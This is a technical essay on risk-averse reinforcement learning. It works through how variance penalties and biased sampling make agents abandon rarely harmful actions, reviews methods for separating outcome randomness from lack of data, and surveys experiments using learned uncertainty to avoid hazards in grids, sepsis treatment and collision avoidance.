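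Suppose the probability of a fall is 0.005 instead of 0.05, and the rewards are still +10 and −40. The action value is 10 − 50 × 0.005 = 9.75. The return variance is 2,500 × 0.005 × 0.995 = 12.4, so the standard deviation is 3.53. With a risk penalty of half a standard deviation, the ledge scores 9.75 − 1.76 = 7.99, so an agent that knew the true figures would prefer it to the safe action, which scores 6.

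Now consider a greedy agent, which never explores at random and has to learn these figures from its own crossings. Until it falls, the ledge scores 10 and the agent keeps crossing. If the first fall comes on visit n, its record contains n − 1 returns of +10 and one of −40. From these it calculates

average = 10 − 50/n

sample variance = 2,500/n

score = 10 − 50/n − 25/√n

The agent abandons the ledge if this score is below 6, which happens when 50/n + 25/√n > 4. Substituting x = 1/√n gives 50x² + 25x − 4 > 0, which is true when x is above 0.1275, or n is below 61.5. So the agent abandons the ledge if it first falls on visit 61 or earlier. A first fall on visit 61 leaves a score of 5.98, and one on visit 62 leaves 6.02.

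In about 26% of runs, the first fall comes within 61 visits (1 − 0.995⁶¹ ≈ 0.26), and the agent then switches to the safe action. The safe action always returns 6, so its score never drops and the agent never goes back to the ledge. It loses an average of 3.75 per decision from then on.

Later falls add to this number. After its k-th fall, the agent leaves if it has made fewer than about 61k crossings. By the ballot theorem, the chance that this ever happens is about 61 × 0.005, so roughly 30% of agents eventually abandon a ledge they should cross.

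Agents wrongly leave mainly because they overestimate the variance. Among agents that leave after their first fall, the median fall comes on the 29th crossing. An agent that first falls then estimates the value as 8.3, a little low but still well above 6. But it estimates the variance as 86, seven times the true figure, and the risk penalty reduces the score to 3.6. Without the penalty, the agent would leave only if its first fall came within 12 visits, which happens in 6% of runs. The penalty makes the mistake of leaving after the first fall more than four times as likely.

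A constant step size can make the problem worse. Suppose an agent has crossed safely so often that its estimates have settled at a value of 10 and a variance of 0. With a step size of 0.1 and the direct method, a single fall moves the value to 5 and the variance to 250, for a score of −2.9. The agent then leaves for good, even if it had crossed a thousand times before. The same happens with any step size above about 0.016, so every agent that keeps crossing with such a step size eventually falls and abandons the ledge.

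### Why underestimated risk gets corrected and overestimated risk does not

On the original ledge, where falls are ten times as common, the same greedy agent makes the opposite mistake. The ledge's true score is 2.05, but an agent that has never fallen gives it a score of 10 and keeps crossing until it falls. In 96% of runs, the first fall comes within 61 visits, and the agent then correctly switches to the safe action.

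An agent that overestimates an action's risk avoids the action, so it collects no evidence to correct its estimate. If it underestimates the risk instead, it keeps taking the action and corrects its estimate only when harm occurs, which is too late to be useful if the harm is irreversible.

The agent can't easily tell which of the two mistakes it is making. A first fall on the 29th crossing leaves the same record on both ledges. This record is only 2.7 times as likely on the dangerous ledge as on the safer one, so it is weak evidence about which ledge the agent is on.

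Random exploration would eventually reveal the difference between the safer ledge and the dangerous one, but it can take very long or cause repeated falls. After a fall on the 29th crossing, an agent on the safer ledge needs 33 more good crossings to raise the score above 6. This takes about 660 steps with ε fixed at 0.1, and about 10³⁰ steps with ε = 1/t. But with ε fixed at 0.1, an agent on the dangerous ledge also keeps crossing in 5% of its steps, so it falls about once every 400 steps for as long as it runs.

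### The hot stove effect

Researchers who study human learning call this asymmetry the hot stove effect, after Mark Twain's remark that a cat that has sat on a hot stove lid will never sit on one again, but won't sit on a cold one either. Denrell and March (2001), in *Adaptation as Information Restriction*, used it to argue that learning by trial and error can also make people and organisations seem averse to risk and resistant to change. Researchers usually attribute these tendencies to personality or culture.

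The effect occurs even if the learner only samples an option less after bad results, rather than avoiding it completely. Denrell (2024) analyzes this case in *Adaptive Sampling Policies Imply Biased Beliefs*. Suppose an option's payoffs are normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The learner draws two payoffs, then draws ten more if their average is positive but only one more if it is negative. Over many runs, the mean of the learner's final average is −0.141, and 59% of learners end up with an average below the true mean of 0.

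This happens because later data dilute good luck more than bad luck. If the first two payoffs average +1, ten more draws bring the expected final average down to 1/6, whereas if they average −1, one more draw brings it up only to −2/3. Denrell proves that the bias is downward for any payoff distribution when the learner takes more later samples after a higher first average. An agent that instead tested an action more after bad results would be too optimistic on average.

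In his example with normal payoffs, the bias is also proportional to the standard deviation, and is −0.705 when the standard deviation is 5. So an agent that learns this way tends to undervalue its most variable actions even without a risk penalty. A penalty on the estimated standard deviation lowers their scores further.

Bayesian learning removes the bias only from the average belief. Denrell shows that the average belief of many Bayesian learners equals the mean of their shared prior, however they choose their sample sizes. But if payoffs and prior are both normal and the learners sample more after good results, most of them still end up with a belief below that mean, while a minority with beliefs far above it keeps the average unchanged.

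Nie, Tian and colleagues (2017), in *Why Adaptively Collected Data Have Negative Bias*, prove a similar result for learners that repeatedly choose among several options. The main condition is that, all else equal, a higher sample average never makes the learner less likely to choose an option. With more than two options, the data from an option the learner passes over must also not affect which of the others it picks. Under these conditions, no option's sample average is too high in expectation, and it is too low whenever the option's own results influence how often the learner samples it. The agent at the ledge meets the main condition despite the risk penalty, because fewer falls in the same number of crossings never make it less likely to cross again.

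Three rounds are enough to produce the bias. Suppose two options each pay 1 with probability 0.5 and 0 otherwise. The learner tries each option once, then repeats the one that paid more, or the first one if they tied. According to the formulas of Nie and colleagues, the expected sample average of each option is then 0.44 instead of 0.5.

In simulations over 500 rounds, greedy sampling left the estimate for the best of three options permanently too low, because the learner sometimes got stuck on a worse one. A method that also favours options with few samples soon removed this bias, but its estimates for the other two options could still remain too low. For an agent concerned with hazards, this is mostly harmless if those options are in fact worse, but even good exploration doesn't produce accurate estimates for every option.

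### Timid mice

An agent can also get stuck without ever having a bad experience, if its initial beliefs are pessimistic enough. *Risking your Tail* (Shen and Dayan, 2024) modelled 26 mice that found a new object in a familiar arena. There was no predator and the object did them no harm, but nine mice never moved from cautious approaches, with the tail kept behind the body, to confident ones. Twelve brave mice soon approached confidently and later lost some of their interest in the object. The remaining five also became confident, but their interest did not decline.

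In the model, each mouse is a Bayesian agent that believes a predator might detect it. It expects this danger to grow the longer it stays at the object, and it can stay for two, three or four turns per visit. When nothing happens, it lowers its estimate of the danger. The mice also differ in how much weight they give to the worst outcomes.

A brave mouse in this model starts with a low and flexible estimate of the danger. After a few safe two-turn visits, it stays for three turns and then four, and after ten visits its estimate is close to zero. A timid mouse starts with a higher estimate that changes little with each observation. It leaves after two turns every time, so it never learns whether staying longer is safe, and after ten visits its estimate has barely changed. Shen and Dayan call this self-censoring and compare it to the persistent avoidance in anxiety and depression.

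The timid mice kept visiting the object, so their visit counts grew, but all these visits were short and the count for longer stays remained at zero. An agent that counts visits only by state would treat the object as familiar without ever having tried a longer stay.

The study doesn't show directly what the mice believed. Shen and Dayan fitted the model to summaries of behaviour and couldn't separate a pessimistic initial belief from a strong aversion to bad outcomes, because both lead to the same short visits.

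## Can an agent separate randomness in the outcomes from its own lack of data?

An agent needs the variance of the return to penalize risk, and the variance of its value estimate to decide whether to explore. An agent that stores its value estimates in a table can keep a visit count next to each one, so it can at least identify the estimates that rest on few outcomes. Most modern agents instead use a neural network, which outputs a value for every action, even those the agent has never tried. Several methods try to estimate both variances from such networks, but they work best where the agent has plenty of data. For an action the agent has rarely tried, the estimated return variance mostly reflects the method's assumptions.

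### Learning the quantiles of a return

The quantile at level τ is the value that the return falls below with probability τ, so the median is the quantile at level 0.5. In one common form of distributional reinforcement learning, the network outputs N numbers for each action, one for each of N evenly spaced levels. Training minimises the quantile loss, which for a return G and an estimated quantile q is

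τ(G − q) if G is above q, and (1 − τ)(q − G) if G is below q

With a table and a step size α, the agent raises q by ατ after every return above it and lowers q by α(1 − τ) after every return below it. These changes balance when a fraction τ of the returns lies below q. An agent that bootstraps replaces G with the reward plus the discounted quantiles of the next state-action pair. The mean of the quantiles then estimates the action value, and their variance estimates the variance of the return.

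In one illustration, Clements and colleagues use 50 quantiles at levels 1/51, 2/51 and so on. On the ledge, where 5% of crossings end in a fall, the lowest two quantiles should be −40 and the other 48 should be 10. Their variance is 96, below the true 118.75. If falls happened once in 1,000 crossings, all 50 quantiles would be 10 and their variance would be 0, even with unlimited data. *Uncertainty Prioritized Experience Replay* (Carrasco-Davis, Lee and colleagues, 2025) reports a slight underestimate even for normally distributed outcomes, because quantiles often miss the regions of low probability.

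Quantiles also move slowly after a large loss, because the size of each update doesn't depend on how far the return was from the quantile. With a step size of 0.1, a fall lowers a quantile by less than 0.1, so it takes more than 500 falls to bring it from 10 to −40. Good crossings raise it again in between. On average, the lowest quantile needs about 16,000 crossings to reach −40, and the second lowest about 46,000. A network whose training procedure adapts its step sizes may be faster.

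### Comparing two networks

After many visits, the data determine the quantiles, and the spread of the quantiles is close to the return variance. For an untried action, the quantiles depend on the network's initial weights and on how the network generalizes from other actions. A wide spread can therefore mean either that the outcomes vary or that the agent has no data.

Clements and colleagues separate the two by asking how much the quantiles would differ between networks that are all plausible given the data. In Bayesian terms, the weights θ of the network have a posterior distribution, and each draw from it gives a different set of quantiles yᵢ(θ). They define

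epistemic uncertainty = average over i of Var_θ(yᵢ)

aleatoric uncertainty = variance over i of E_θ(yᵢ)

The epistemic part measures how much the networks disagree about each quantile. For the aleatoric part, one averages each quantile across the networks first and then measures the spread of these averages. Because it is expensive to sample many networks, they estimate both parts from just two, A and B:

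epistemic estimate = half the average of (yᵢ(A) − yᵢ(B))²

aleatoric estimate = covariance over i of yᵢ(A) and yᵢ(B)

Suppose that the networks give these three quantiles for an action:

| | Low | Middle | High | Mean | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network A | 2 | 6 | 10 | 6 | 10.67 |
| Network B | 4 | 6 | 14 | 8 | 18.67 |
| Gap | 2 | 0 | 4 | 2 | 2.67 |

The squared gaps are 4, 0 and 16, and half their average is 3.33. For the covariance, we subtract each network's mean from its quantiles, which gives (−4, 0, 4) and (−4, −2, 6). The products are 16, 0 and 24, and their average is 13.33. The two networks' variances average 14.67, which is 1.33 higher than the covariance.

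This excess is half the variance of the gaps. It would be zero if every quantile of network B were exactly 2 higher than the same quantile of network A. Clements and colleagues prove that the variance of a single network overestimates aleatoric uncertainty, as they define it, on average whenever the plausible networks disagree about the shape of the distribution.

Their epistemic uncertainty also differs from the value-estimate variance. Of the 3.33 in the example, 2 is half the squared difference between the two estimated action values, 6 and 8, and the other 1.33 is disagreement about shape. On the ledge, disagreement about shape can make up most of their measure. After 10,000 crossings, the value-estimate variance is 0.012, but with very many quantiles their measure would still be about 3. The agent remains unsure whether each quantile close to the 5% level is −40 or 10, so the measure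 shrinks only as 1/√n here, while the value-estimate variance shrinks as 1/n.

Two networks also give a rough estimate. If a network's errors shift all its quantiles together by a normally distributed amount, the epistemic estimate is less than a tenth of the right value about a quarter of the time. Adding quantiles makes the estimates precise only if the errors of different outputs are uncorrelated, which Clements and colleagues assume in their proof. They tested this on a small regression problem. With 10 units per layer, each network's outputs were strongly correlated and the uncertainty estimates were poor. With 100 units, the results were close to those from an ensemble of 20 networks.

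They acknowledge that bootstrapping adds another problem. Both networks learn from the same targets, so their disagreement reflects uncertainty about the target, not about the full return. For example, on a familiar path to a rarely crossed ledge, the two networks can agree closely even though both copy the same poor estimate of the ledge's value.

### What "unbiased" refers to

Clements and colleagues prove that their two estimators are unbiased, meaning that over many draws of A and B from the posterior, the estimates average to the two quantities defined above. Those quantities describe the agent's beliefs, so the proof doesn't imply that the aleatoric estimate is right on average about the environment.

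We can calculate the difference exactly for an idealised agent. Suppose it knows that the ledge returns either 10 or −40, considers every probability of a fall between 0 and 1 equally likely at first, and updates this belief correctly. With very many quantiles, its posterior gives:

| Average under the agent's beliefs | No crossings | Ten safe crossings |
|---|---|---|
| Variance of a single network's quantiles | 416.7 | 176.3 |
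| Aleatoric estimate (covariance) | 208.3 | 91.3 |
| Epistemic estimate | 416.7 | 99.6 |
| Value-estimate variance | 208.3 | 14.7 |

If the fall probabilities of many ledges follow the agent's initial belief, the true return variance averages 176.3 among the ledges that ten agents in a row each cross once without a fall. This matches the first row, the quantity that Clements and colleagues call biased. Their own estimate is about half as large because it averages quantiles across possible ledges. Each ledge's quantiles jump from −40 to 10 at a different level, so averaging them blurs the jump and reduces the spread.

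A real network's posterior is only an approximation, and its spread in unfamiliar states may come from the initial weights rather than any reasonable belief about outcomes. The covariance can therefore still be the better choice in practice. It led to fewer falls in the cliff experiment, which the next section describes, but the proof of unbiasedness is not a reason to expect this advantage.

Ten safe crossings of the ledge leave the same record as ten tries of an action that always returns 10, so any method that uses only this record has to assign both actions the same return variance. How large that variance is depends on what the agent assumed beforehand.

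### Actions the agent has never tried

Clements and colleagues assume a normal prior over the weights, centred on 0. Before any data arrive, the average value of each quantile across the plausible networks is 0. Since these averages are all equal, the aleatoric uncertainty is 0 and all of the uncertainty is epistemic.

They present this as a check that the definitions make sense, and the definitions do make sense as a description of what the agent knows. But if an agent uses the aleatoric estimate to set a risk penalty, an untried action gets no penalty. The estimate is 0 because the prior is centred on 0, since the same definition gave 208.3 for the idealised agent above, which also had no data.

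Their agent subtracts the risk penalty from each estimated value, then draws a random number from a normal distribution centered on the result and takes the action with the highest draw. The variance of each draw is the estimated epistemic variance times a constant β. Suppose the untried ledge has an estimated value of 0 and an epistemic variance of 100, while the agent knows that the safe action returns 6. With β = 0.2, the value they used in a set of simplified Atari games, the draws for the ledge have a standard deviation of 4.5. The agent then picks the ledge in about 9% of decisions until it learns more, and the risk penalty does not make that choice less likely.

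This behaviour is useful for exploration. A version without a risk penalty scored better than three standard agents on the five games. Even at the end of training, it chose actions other than the one with the highest estimated value 10–20% of the time. The scores support using the epistemic estimate to guide exploration, but they don't test the return variance.

The epistemic estimate can also start too low. Mai, Mani and Paull (2022), in *Sample Efficient Deep Reinforcement Learning via Uncertainty Estimation*, point out that newly initialised networks all predict small values, so they disagree little when the agent knows least. If their predictions for the ledge have a standard deviation of 0.1 around 0, the agent will almost never try it when the safe action returns 6. One remedy, from Osband and colleagues' work on randomized priors, is to add the output of a fixed random network to the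 output of each trained one. These sums differ widely until training teaches the networks to compensate. The designer must choose the scale of the random output, so the initial uncertainty is again an assumption.

### Choosing which experiences to learn from

Carrasco-Davis and colleagues extended these estimators to experience replay, a common method in which an agent stores past transitions in a buffer and learns from them repeatedly. In the prioritised version, the agent replays transitions with large TD errors more often, which can waste updates on noise. Even if an agent has the ledge's value exactly right, the TD error is 2.5 after a good crossing and −47.5 after a fall, and more training won't reduce these errors.

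They also saw a weakness in measuring epistemic uncertainty only by disagreement. If all the networks start out the same, or training leads them to the same mistake, they agree although they are wrong. They therefore start from the average squared distance between all the quantiles and the target, and split it into three parts:

total = (target − average prediction)² + epistemic + aleatoric

The first part is new. They add it to the epistemic part and call the sum the target epistemic uncertainty, E. With A for the aleatoric part, the replay priority is

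½ log(1 + E/A)

This formula is the information gain from a single observation when the belief and the noise are both normally distributed. If the agent's belief about a mean has variance E and each observation has variance A, one observation reduces E to EA/(E + A). The priority is the resulting drop in entropy, a measure of how spread out the belief is. An agent that is equally unsure about the means of two actions learns more by trying the one with less noisy outcomes.

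If E were exactly the variance of the value estimate, it would equal A/n. The return variance would then cancel, and the priority would be ½ log(1 + 1/n), which depends only on the visit count. In practice, the squared distance to the target prevents this, because it depends on the single outcome in the buffer and so contains some of the randomness that the method is meant to remove. On a perfectly learned ledge, the priority is 0.026 for a good crossing and 1.5 for a fall. This makes a fall 58 times as likely to be replayed as a good crossing, compared with 19 times under ordinary prioritisation by TD error. Dividing by A still stops an action from being replayed more merely because its noise is on a larger scale.

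Their first test was a choice between five actions with the same average reward of 2 and noise that rose from a standard deviation of 0.1 to 2.1. Prioritising by TD error replayed the noisiest action too often and learned the average rewards more slowly. The new priority did about as well as one based on the true error of each estimate, which only the experimenters knew. Prioritising by inverse visit counts performed between these two and TD error. They attribute this to the fact that counts don't reflect how much more slowly an agent learns about noisy actions. When they gave the actions different averages, including the distance to the target helped more.

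In a gridworld with random rewards near the start and a large fixed reward at the end, the new method again learned faster. Replay based on TD errors favoured the random rewards, while the new priority favoured the later part of the route. This experiment used inverse visit counts for the epistemic uncertainty, so it shows that the priority is useful but doesn't test whether networks can estimate that uncertainty.

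The largest test ran an ensemble of ten predictors on 57 Atari games. The ensemble had a higher median score than every comparison agent, including an otherwise identical ensemble that used TD errors. When only the priority was changed, the ratio also beat the epistemic part alone, which suggests that the aleatoric estimate contained useful information. However, each game had only three runs, and the authors tuned some settings for their own method while using published settings for the older agents. Better scores also don't establish that either estimate was accurate, because a ratio can rank transitions well even if both of its parts are wrong by the same factor.

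### Networks that output a variance

A simpler approach is to have one network output a mean μ and a variance σ² for each input. Training usually assumes normally distributed outcomes and minimises the negative log-likelihood,

½ log σ² + (Y − μ)² / (2σ²)

where Y is the observed outcome. A large σ² reduces the cost of an error but increases the first term, so with enough data and a flexible network, the best σ² is the true variance.

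If the agent has never fallen, every outcome on the ledge is 10, and the loss keeps decreasing as σ² approaches 0. With μ = 10 and σ² = 0.01, the first fall produces a gradient of 50/0.01 = 5,000 for the mean, compared with 50 when σ² is 1.

*On the Pitfalls of Heteroscedastic Uncertainty Estimation with Probabilistic Neural Networks* (Seitzer, Tavakoli and colleagues, 2022) shows how a network that predicts both a mean μ and a variance σ² can count its own errors as noise in the outcomes. The gradient for the mean is (μ − Y)/σ², where Y is the observed outcome, so training gives less weight to outcomes where the predicted variance is high. Early in training, the network fits some regions badly and raises σ² there to account for the errors. The lower weight then slows improvement in those regions further, and σ² continues to include the network's errors.

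They demonstrated this with a sine wave of height 0.4 and noise with a standard deviation of only 0.01. After ten million updates, the network still fitted part of the wave poorly and predicted a large variance there. A network trained on squared error alone fitted the mean well after 100,000 updates. On another dataset, where the task was to predict how an object moves when pushed, standard training largely ignored the fraction of the data that mattered most, the cases in which the objects interacted.

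The same weighting also determines how much each visit affects learning. Suppose one network covers both the ledge, with a predicted variance of 118.75, and another action with a variance of 1. If the errors are the same size, 100 crossings of the ledge affect the shared weights about as much as 0.84 visits to the other action. This is sensible if the variance is real, because noisy outcomes carry less information about the mean. If the variance only reflects a poor fit, the agent gives too little influence to the data it most needs.

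Seitzer and colleagues reduce the problem by multiplying each term of the loss by σ^(2β), which they treat as a constant when calculating gradients. Setting β = 0 gives the original loss, while with β = 1 the mean learns as it would from squared error and the network still outputs a variance. They found that β = 0.5 generally gave the best compromise. With that value, the 100 crossings in the example would count as about nine visits. The weighting helps the network fit the mean, but it can't supply outcomes missing from the data.

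Where data are thin, the variance is often too low instead. In *Reliable training and estimation of variance networks*, Detlefsen, Jørgensen and Hauberg (2019) fitted 500 points from a wavy curve whose noise increased from left to right. The predicted mean was almost perfect within the data, but the predicted variance was much too low and didn't increase outside the data, where the mean was wrong.

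They attribute this to the amount of local data. A single outcome gives some information about the mean but none about the variance unless the mean is already known. Networks usually train on small random batches, and a point from a thinly sampled region may have no neighbours in its batch, in which case it only informs the estimate of the mean. Even when the mean is known, one squared error is not enough to estimate the variance reliably, because for a normal distribution it falls below the true variance 68% of the time. On the ledge, an agent that knew the true mean of 7.5 would get a squared error of 6.25 from 95% of its crossings.

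Detlefsen and colleagues combine four remedies. They build batches from neighbouring points, train the mean and variance in turn, predict a distribution over possible variances instead of a single value, and make the variance approach a preset level far from the data. The combination gave the best likelihood on 10 of 13 standard datasets, with the neighbouring batches and the distribution over variances contributing most. The preset level gives unfamiliar inputs a high variance, but the designer chooses that level. The method also combines randomness in the outcomes and lack of data into one variance, so an agent couldn't use it to decide whether to explore or stay away.

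In reinforcement learning, the targets also change as the agent learns. Mai and colleagues split the variance of a TD target into a part from errors in the network's predictions and a part from random rewards, transitions and actions. They note that a variance network's estimate also includes changes in the targets as the policy improves. An action with a perfectly predictable return can therefore appear random for a while, and more visits under the old policy wouldn't correct this. Their agents gave less weight to uncertain targets and learned faster in several tasks. This weighting required only a rough idea of which targets were unreliable.

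### Do the two uncertainties really come apart?

Charpentier and colleagues propose four requirements for testing such methods. Epistemic uncertainty should fall during training, and it should be higher in environments very different from the training environment. The other two requirements compare ways of choosing actions. An agent can draw a value for each action, either from its beliefs about the mean outcome or from the estimated distribution of outcomes, and take the action with the highest draw. Drawing from its beliefs should lead to faster learning and better results in altered environments.

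Researchers combined four methods with a standard deep Q-learning agent and tested them on three simple control tasks, such as balancing a pole on a cart. The methods were dropout, ensembles, deep kernel learning (which puts a statistical model with built-in uncertainty on top of a neural network) and evidential networks. Epistemic uncertainty, the part due to lack of data, decreased during training only for the evidential network. For the other three, it increased or failed to settle. Dropout and ensembles were poor at identifying inputs of pure noise. Deep kernel learning identified them well, but it doesn't estimate epistemic uncertainty separately from randomness in the outcomes.

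The evidential network, which met all four requirements, works much like a learned visit count. It estimates how common similar inputs were in training and converts this into a number of observations n. It then averages its prediction with a wide prior, which counts as one observation. If the prior has a mean of 0 and a variance of 100, an untried ledge has a return variance of 100. After ten safe crossings, if n is 10, averaging the means and the mean squares gives a variance of 17.4. This agent is more cautious than one whose variance estimate starts at 0, but its variance comes from the prior and keeps shrinking until the first fall.

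None of the four requirements compares the estimated return variance with the true one, so a method could meet all four and still give the wrong risk penalty. They are more useful for ruling out bad estimates of epistemic uncertainty than for confirming that estimates of aleatoric uncertainty are good.

Other researchers check whether the two estimates rise and fall together across inputs. *Benchmarking Uncertainty Disentanglement* (2024) reports extreme correlations between them for some image classification methods. Some correlation is unavoidable, since even the true aleatoric uncertainty had a rank correlation of up to 0.45 with the epistemic estimates on the ImageNet collection of photographs. Combining two unrelated methods gave less correlated estimates that still performed reasonably well. The authors suspect the correlation was lower because the two methods measure at different points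 in the network, whereas a common alternative derives both estimates from the same outputs. The two-network estimators of Clements and colleagues also derive both from the same outputs.

*Measuring Orthogonality as the Blind-Spot of Uncertainty Disentanglement* (2024) warns against relying on correlation alone. If the true uncertainties are correlated, good estimates of them must be correlated too. A risk penalty produces such a correlation, because an agent that avoids actions with variable returns visits them less, so its value estimates for those actions are also the least certain. Two estimates can also be uncorrelated because one is mostly noise.

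Detlefsen and colleagues made a more informative comparison, using known variances. They took daily maximum temperatures from more than 130 years and treated the variance across years as the true value for each day. Their combined method had the smallest error, with an ensemble and a Gaussian process (a statistical model with built-in uncertainty) close behind. An ordinary variance network, a Bayesian network and dropout all severely underestimated the variance. However, temperatures vary every year, so even a short record shows some of their spread, while a short record of the ledge usually shows none.

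## Has learned uncertainty kept agents away from hazards in tests?

Learned uncertainty has kept agents away from hazards in simulation when the hazard was frequent and the agent survived it. Several teams have trained agents to avoid danger by estimating how variable or uncertain an outcome is. Most of these experiments date from 2018 to 2021, and the agents usually met the hazard many times before learning to avoid it. Three studies from 2026 replace the variance with a measure that counts only bad outcomes, and one of them also allows for how little the agent may know about the hazard.

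### A cliff with wind

Clements and colleagues ran the clearest of the early tests, first released in 2019. Their grid has two rows of five squares, and the shorter route runs along a windy ledge beside a cliff. The agent loses a point at each step and gains 10 at the goal. The ledge route scores 4.8 on average, and the detour always scores 4. If the agent subtracts half a standard deviation from each route's average score, it should prefer the detour once it estimates the ledge route's standard deviation at more than 1.6, because 4.8 − 0.5 × 1.6 = 4.

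Four agents, trained with 30 random seeds, differed only in how they chose actions. A standard agent that explored at random fell most often. A version that explored according to its uncertainty, but had no risk penalty, kept using the ledge and falling off it. Both versions with a penalty learned to take the detour. The last three agents differed only in the penalty, so the penalty caused the switch to the detour.

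One of the two cautious agents estimated the return variance from the spread of a single network's quantiles. It overestimated the variance and took longer to find the detour, probably because its estimate was also high for an unfamiliar safe route. The other cautious agent used the covariance between two networks and had the fewest falls of all the agents.

Even the best agent fell during training, because it had no data on gusts before the first one. The experiment therefore shows that a learned variance can stop an agent from repeating a frequent accident, but not that the agent can avoid the first one.

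### From a grid to a hospital

*Enabling risk-aware Reinforcement Learning for medical interventions through uncertainty decomposition* (Festor, Luise and colleagues, 2021) applied the same method to a similar cliff with a 20% chance of wind at each step. The estimated return variance was higher where the wind could still do the most damage, and declined towards the goal. Uncertainty due to lack of data was higher in the squares near the far end, which the agent visited less because it often fell before reaching them.

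They also thinned out the data for one state in a deterministic 7 × 7 grid by storing each transition from the central square with a probability of only 1%. The method correctly marked that square as uncertain. This tests visit frequency directly, but the grid contains no hazard for the agent to miss.

Festor and colleagues mainly applied their method to treating sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The agent learned from intensive-care records to recommend doses of fluids and blood-pressure drugs for successive four-hour periods. The 752 patient states and 25 possible treatments make 18,800 state-action pairs, many with little or no data. The agent was generally less certain in states with fewer visits. The researchers propose showing clinicians both a confidence score and the expected variability of the patient's outcome.

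The study presents this as a proof of concept. The true outcome variance for these patients is unknown, and the study didn't measure whether the estimates would have prevented any harm. If a treatment is occasionally fatal but the records contain only a few uses of it and no deaths, the estimated variability may well be low. The clinician would then have to rely on the confidence score for a warning.

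### Replaying the worst outcomes

An agent can also use variance to choose which stored transitions to learn from. In *Replay For Safety* (Szlak and Shamir, 2021), the agent replays stored transitions in half of its updates. It picks state-action pairs in proportion to the variance of their immediate reward, and within a pair it strongly favours the worst recorded outcome. It therefore underestimates the value of actions whose rewards vary.

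The first grid contains moves that give a reward of +100 with probability 0.6 and −100 with probability 0.4, an average of +20. If half of the updates for such a move come from replay, its apparent average falls to −40. The second grid has a cliff with a penalty of 12 for falling, and one action in ten sends the agent in a random direction. In both grids, ordinary Q-learning took the dangerous route, while the replay agent took a safer one.

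Two older methods each succeeded in one grid and failed in the other. Mihatsch and Neuneier's 2002 method gives disappointments more weight than pleasant surprises. It avoided the risky payments but failed at the cliff with every weight Szlak and Shamir tried. Some of these agents walked along the edge, and others jumped off at once. Gaskett's 2003 method plans for the worst path that chance could produce. It worked at the cliff but not in the first grid, where movement is certain and only the rewards are random. An agent's caution may therefore depend on whether chance affects its movement or its rewards.

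The replay method has a similar limitation, because it measures only the immediate reward. In the two-step version of the ledge from an earlier section, the reward is always 0 for stepping out, 10 at the far side and −40 in mid-air. None of these rewards varies, so the method replays nothing, however often the agent falls. The return from stepping out still has a variance of 118.75, but the method doesn't use it.

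The agent also can't replay a fall it has never had. Szlak and Shamir's proof of convergence requires the agent to keep trying every action forever, and their experiments come close to that. Each grid has fewer than 100 state-action pairs, so 50,000 training episodes give each pair more than 500 visits on average.

### Predicting collisions directly

Other agents learn the probability of an accident instead of inferring danger from the spread of returns. Lütjens, Everett and How (2018), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Model Uncertainty Estimates*, trained five networks to predict whether a vehicle would collide with a moving obstacle. They sampled each network 20 times with parts of it switched off at random, which gives 100 predictions for each of 11 possible movements. The vehicle then chooses the movement with the lowest cost:

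25 × average collision probability + 200 × variance of the predictions + 2 × time to the goal

The variance measures how much the predictions disagree, so it reflects a lack of data rather than randomness in the outcomes. A standard deviation of 0.1 among the predictions adds 2 to the cost, as much as an 8-percentage-point increase in collision probability.

They then tested the vehicle under four conditions that it had not met in training:

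| Condition | Total variance of the predictions | Collisions compared with a vehicle that ignored the variance |
|---|---|---|
| As in training | 0.36 | About the same |
| Added noise | 0.82 | Fewer |
| Hidden obstacle velocity | 1.37 | Fewer |
| A fifth of observations missing | 1.93 | About the same |
| Hidden obstacle position | 2.41 | Fewer |

The variance rose in all four new conditions, and collisions fell in three of them. This is evidence that an agent can become more careful in unfamiliar situations before it has had an accident there. But the variance did not rise significantly after a fifth, arguably more important change, in which Lütjens and colleagues replaced the cooperative moving obstacles used in training with uncooperative ones. The networks may have generalised well enough to handle both kinds, or they may have been overconfident.

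The penalty also interfered with learning. When an obstacle stood close to the starting point and the penalty was constant throughout training, 80% of runs ended in a collision because the vehicle never explored a way around. This is a version of the avoidance trap described in the section on rarely visited actions. To solve this, the researchers started the penalty's weight at −50,000, so that the vehicle sought out uncertain movements, and gradually raised it to 200, so that it became cautious later in training.

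*Lyapunov-based uncertainty-aware safe reinforcement learning* (Jeddi, Dehghani and Shafieezadeh, 2021) combined similar predictions with a hard limit on accidents. Its agent crosses a grid with obstacles, makes a random move 5% of the time, and may hit at most one or five obstacles per crossing, depending on the version of the task. The agent stayed within the limit from early in training and did better than three other methods.

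It is unclear how much caution about uncertainty contributed to this result. The agent minimises a cost that includes the standard deviation of its predictions, with a reported weight of −2,000. If the minus sign is correct, this term makes uncertain actions more attractive. Jeddi and colleagues also changed other parts of the agent, including its memory, and any of these changes could explain the improvement.

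### What these tests leave out

The hazards in the early grids are frequent enough for an agent to discover them quickly:

| Test | Chance of harm | Visits for a 95% chance of one |
|---|---|---|
| Szlak and Shamir, risky payments | 40% per risky move | 6 |
| Festor and colleagues, cliff | 20% per step | 14 |
| Clements and colleagues, cliff | 5% per step | 59 |
| Szlak and Shamir, cliff | about 2.5% per step at the edge | 119 |

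The last row assumes that a failed action is equally likely to go in any of four directions. None of these early tests includes a hazard as rare as one in 1,000 visits. For such a hazard, the last column would be about 3,000.

All of these agents also continue to learn after an accident. If a fall were fatal, every agent still running would have a record without falls. Its estimated variance for the ledge would be 0 after ten crossings or after 100, so more experience would never correct the estimate. *Experience Constrained Hierarchical Federated Reinforcement Learning for Large-scale UAV Teams* (2026) does include permanent losses in its simulation of drone fleets. Drones are more likely to fail where the hazard is greater, and a drone that fails collects no more data. However, the fleet's objective contains no risk penalty, so the study doesn't test whether a learned variance would have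 saved any drones.

The tests also leave out state-action pairs that the agent has never visited, because the grids are so small that an agent that explores at all soon tries every pair. Lütjens and colleagues come closest to testing such pairs by putting a vehicle in unfamiliar conditions, but their vehicle measures disagreement between predictions, not the variance of returns.

### Variance is not harm

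An agent with perfect variance estimates for every action could still choose badly, because variance measures how much outcomes differ, not how bad they are. For example, an action that always leads to the same disastrous outcome has zero variance.

A low average return usually keeps an agent away from a certain disaster, but not always. Suppose one action always returns −40, while another returns −40 with probability 0.9 and +10 otherwise. The second action is never worse than the first. Its average return is −35 and its standard deviation is 15, so a penalty of half a standard deviation lowers its score to −35 − 7.5 = −42.5. The agent therefore chooses the certain −40 and gives up a 10% chance of +10.

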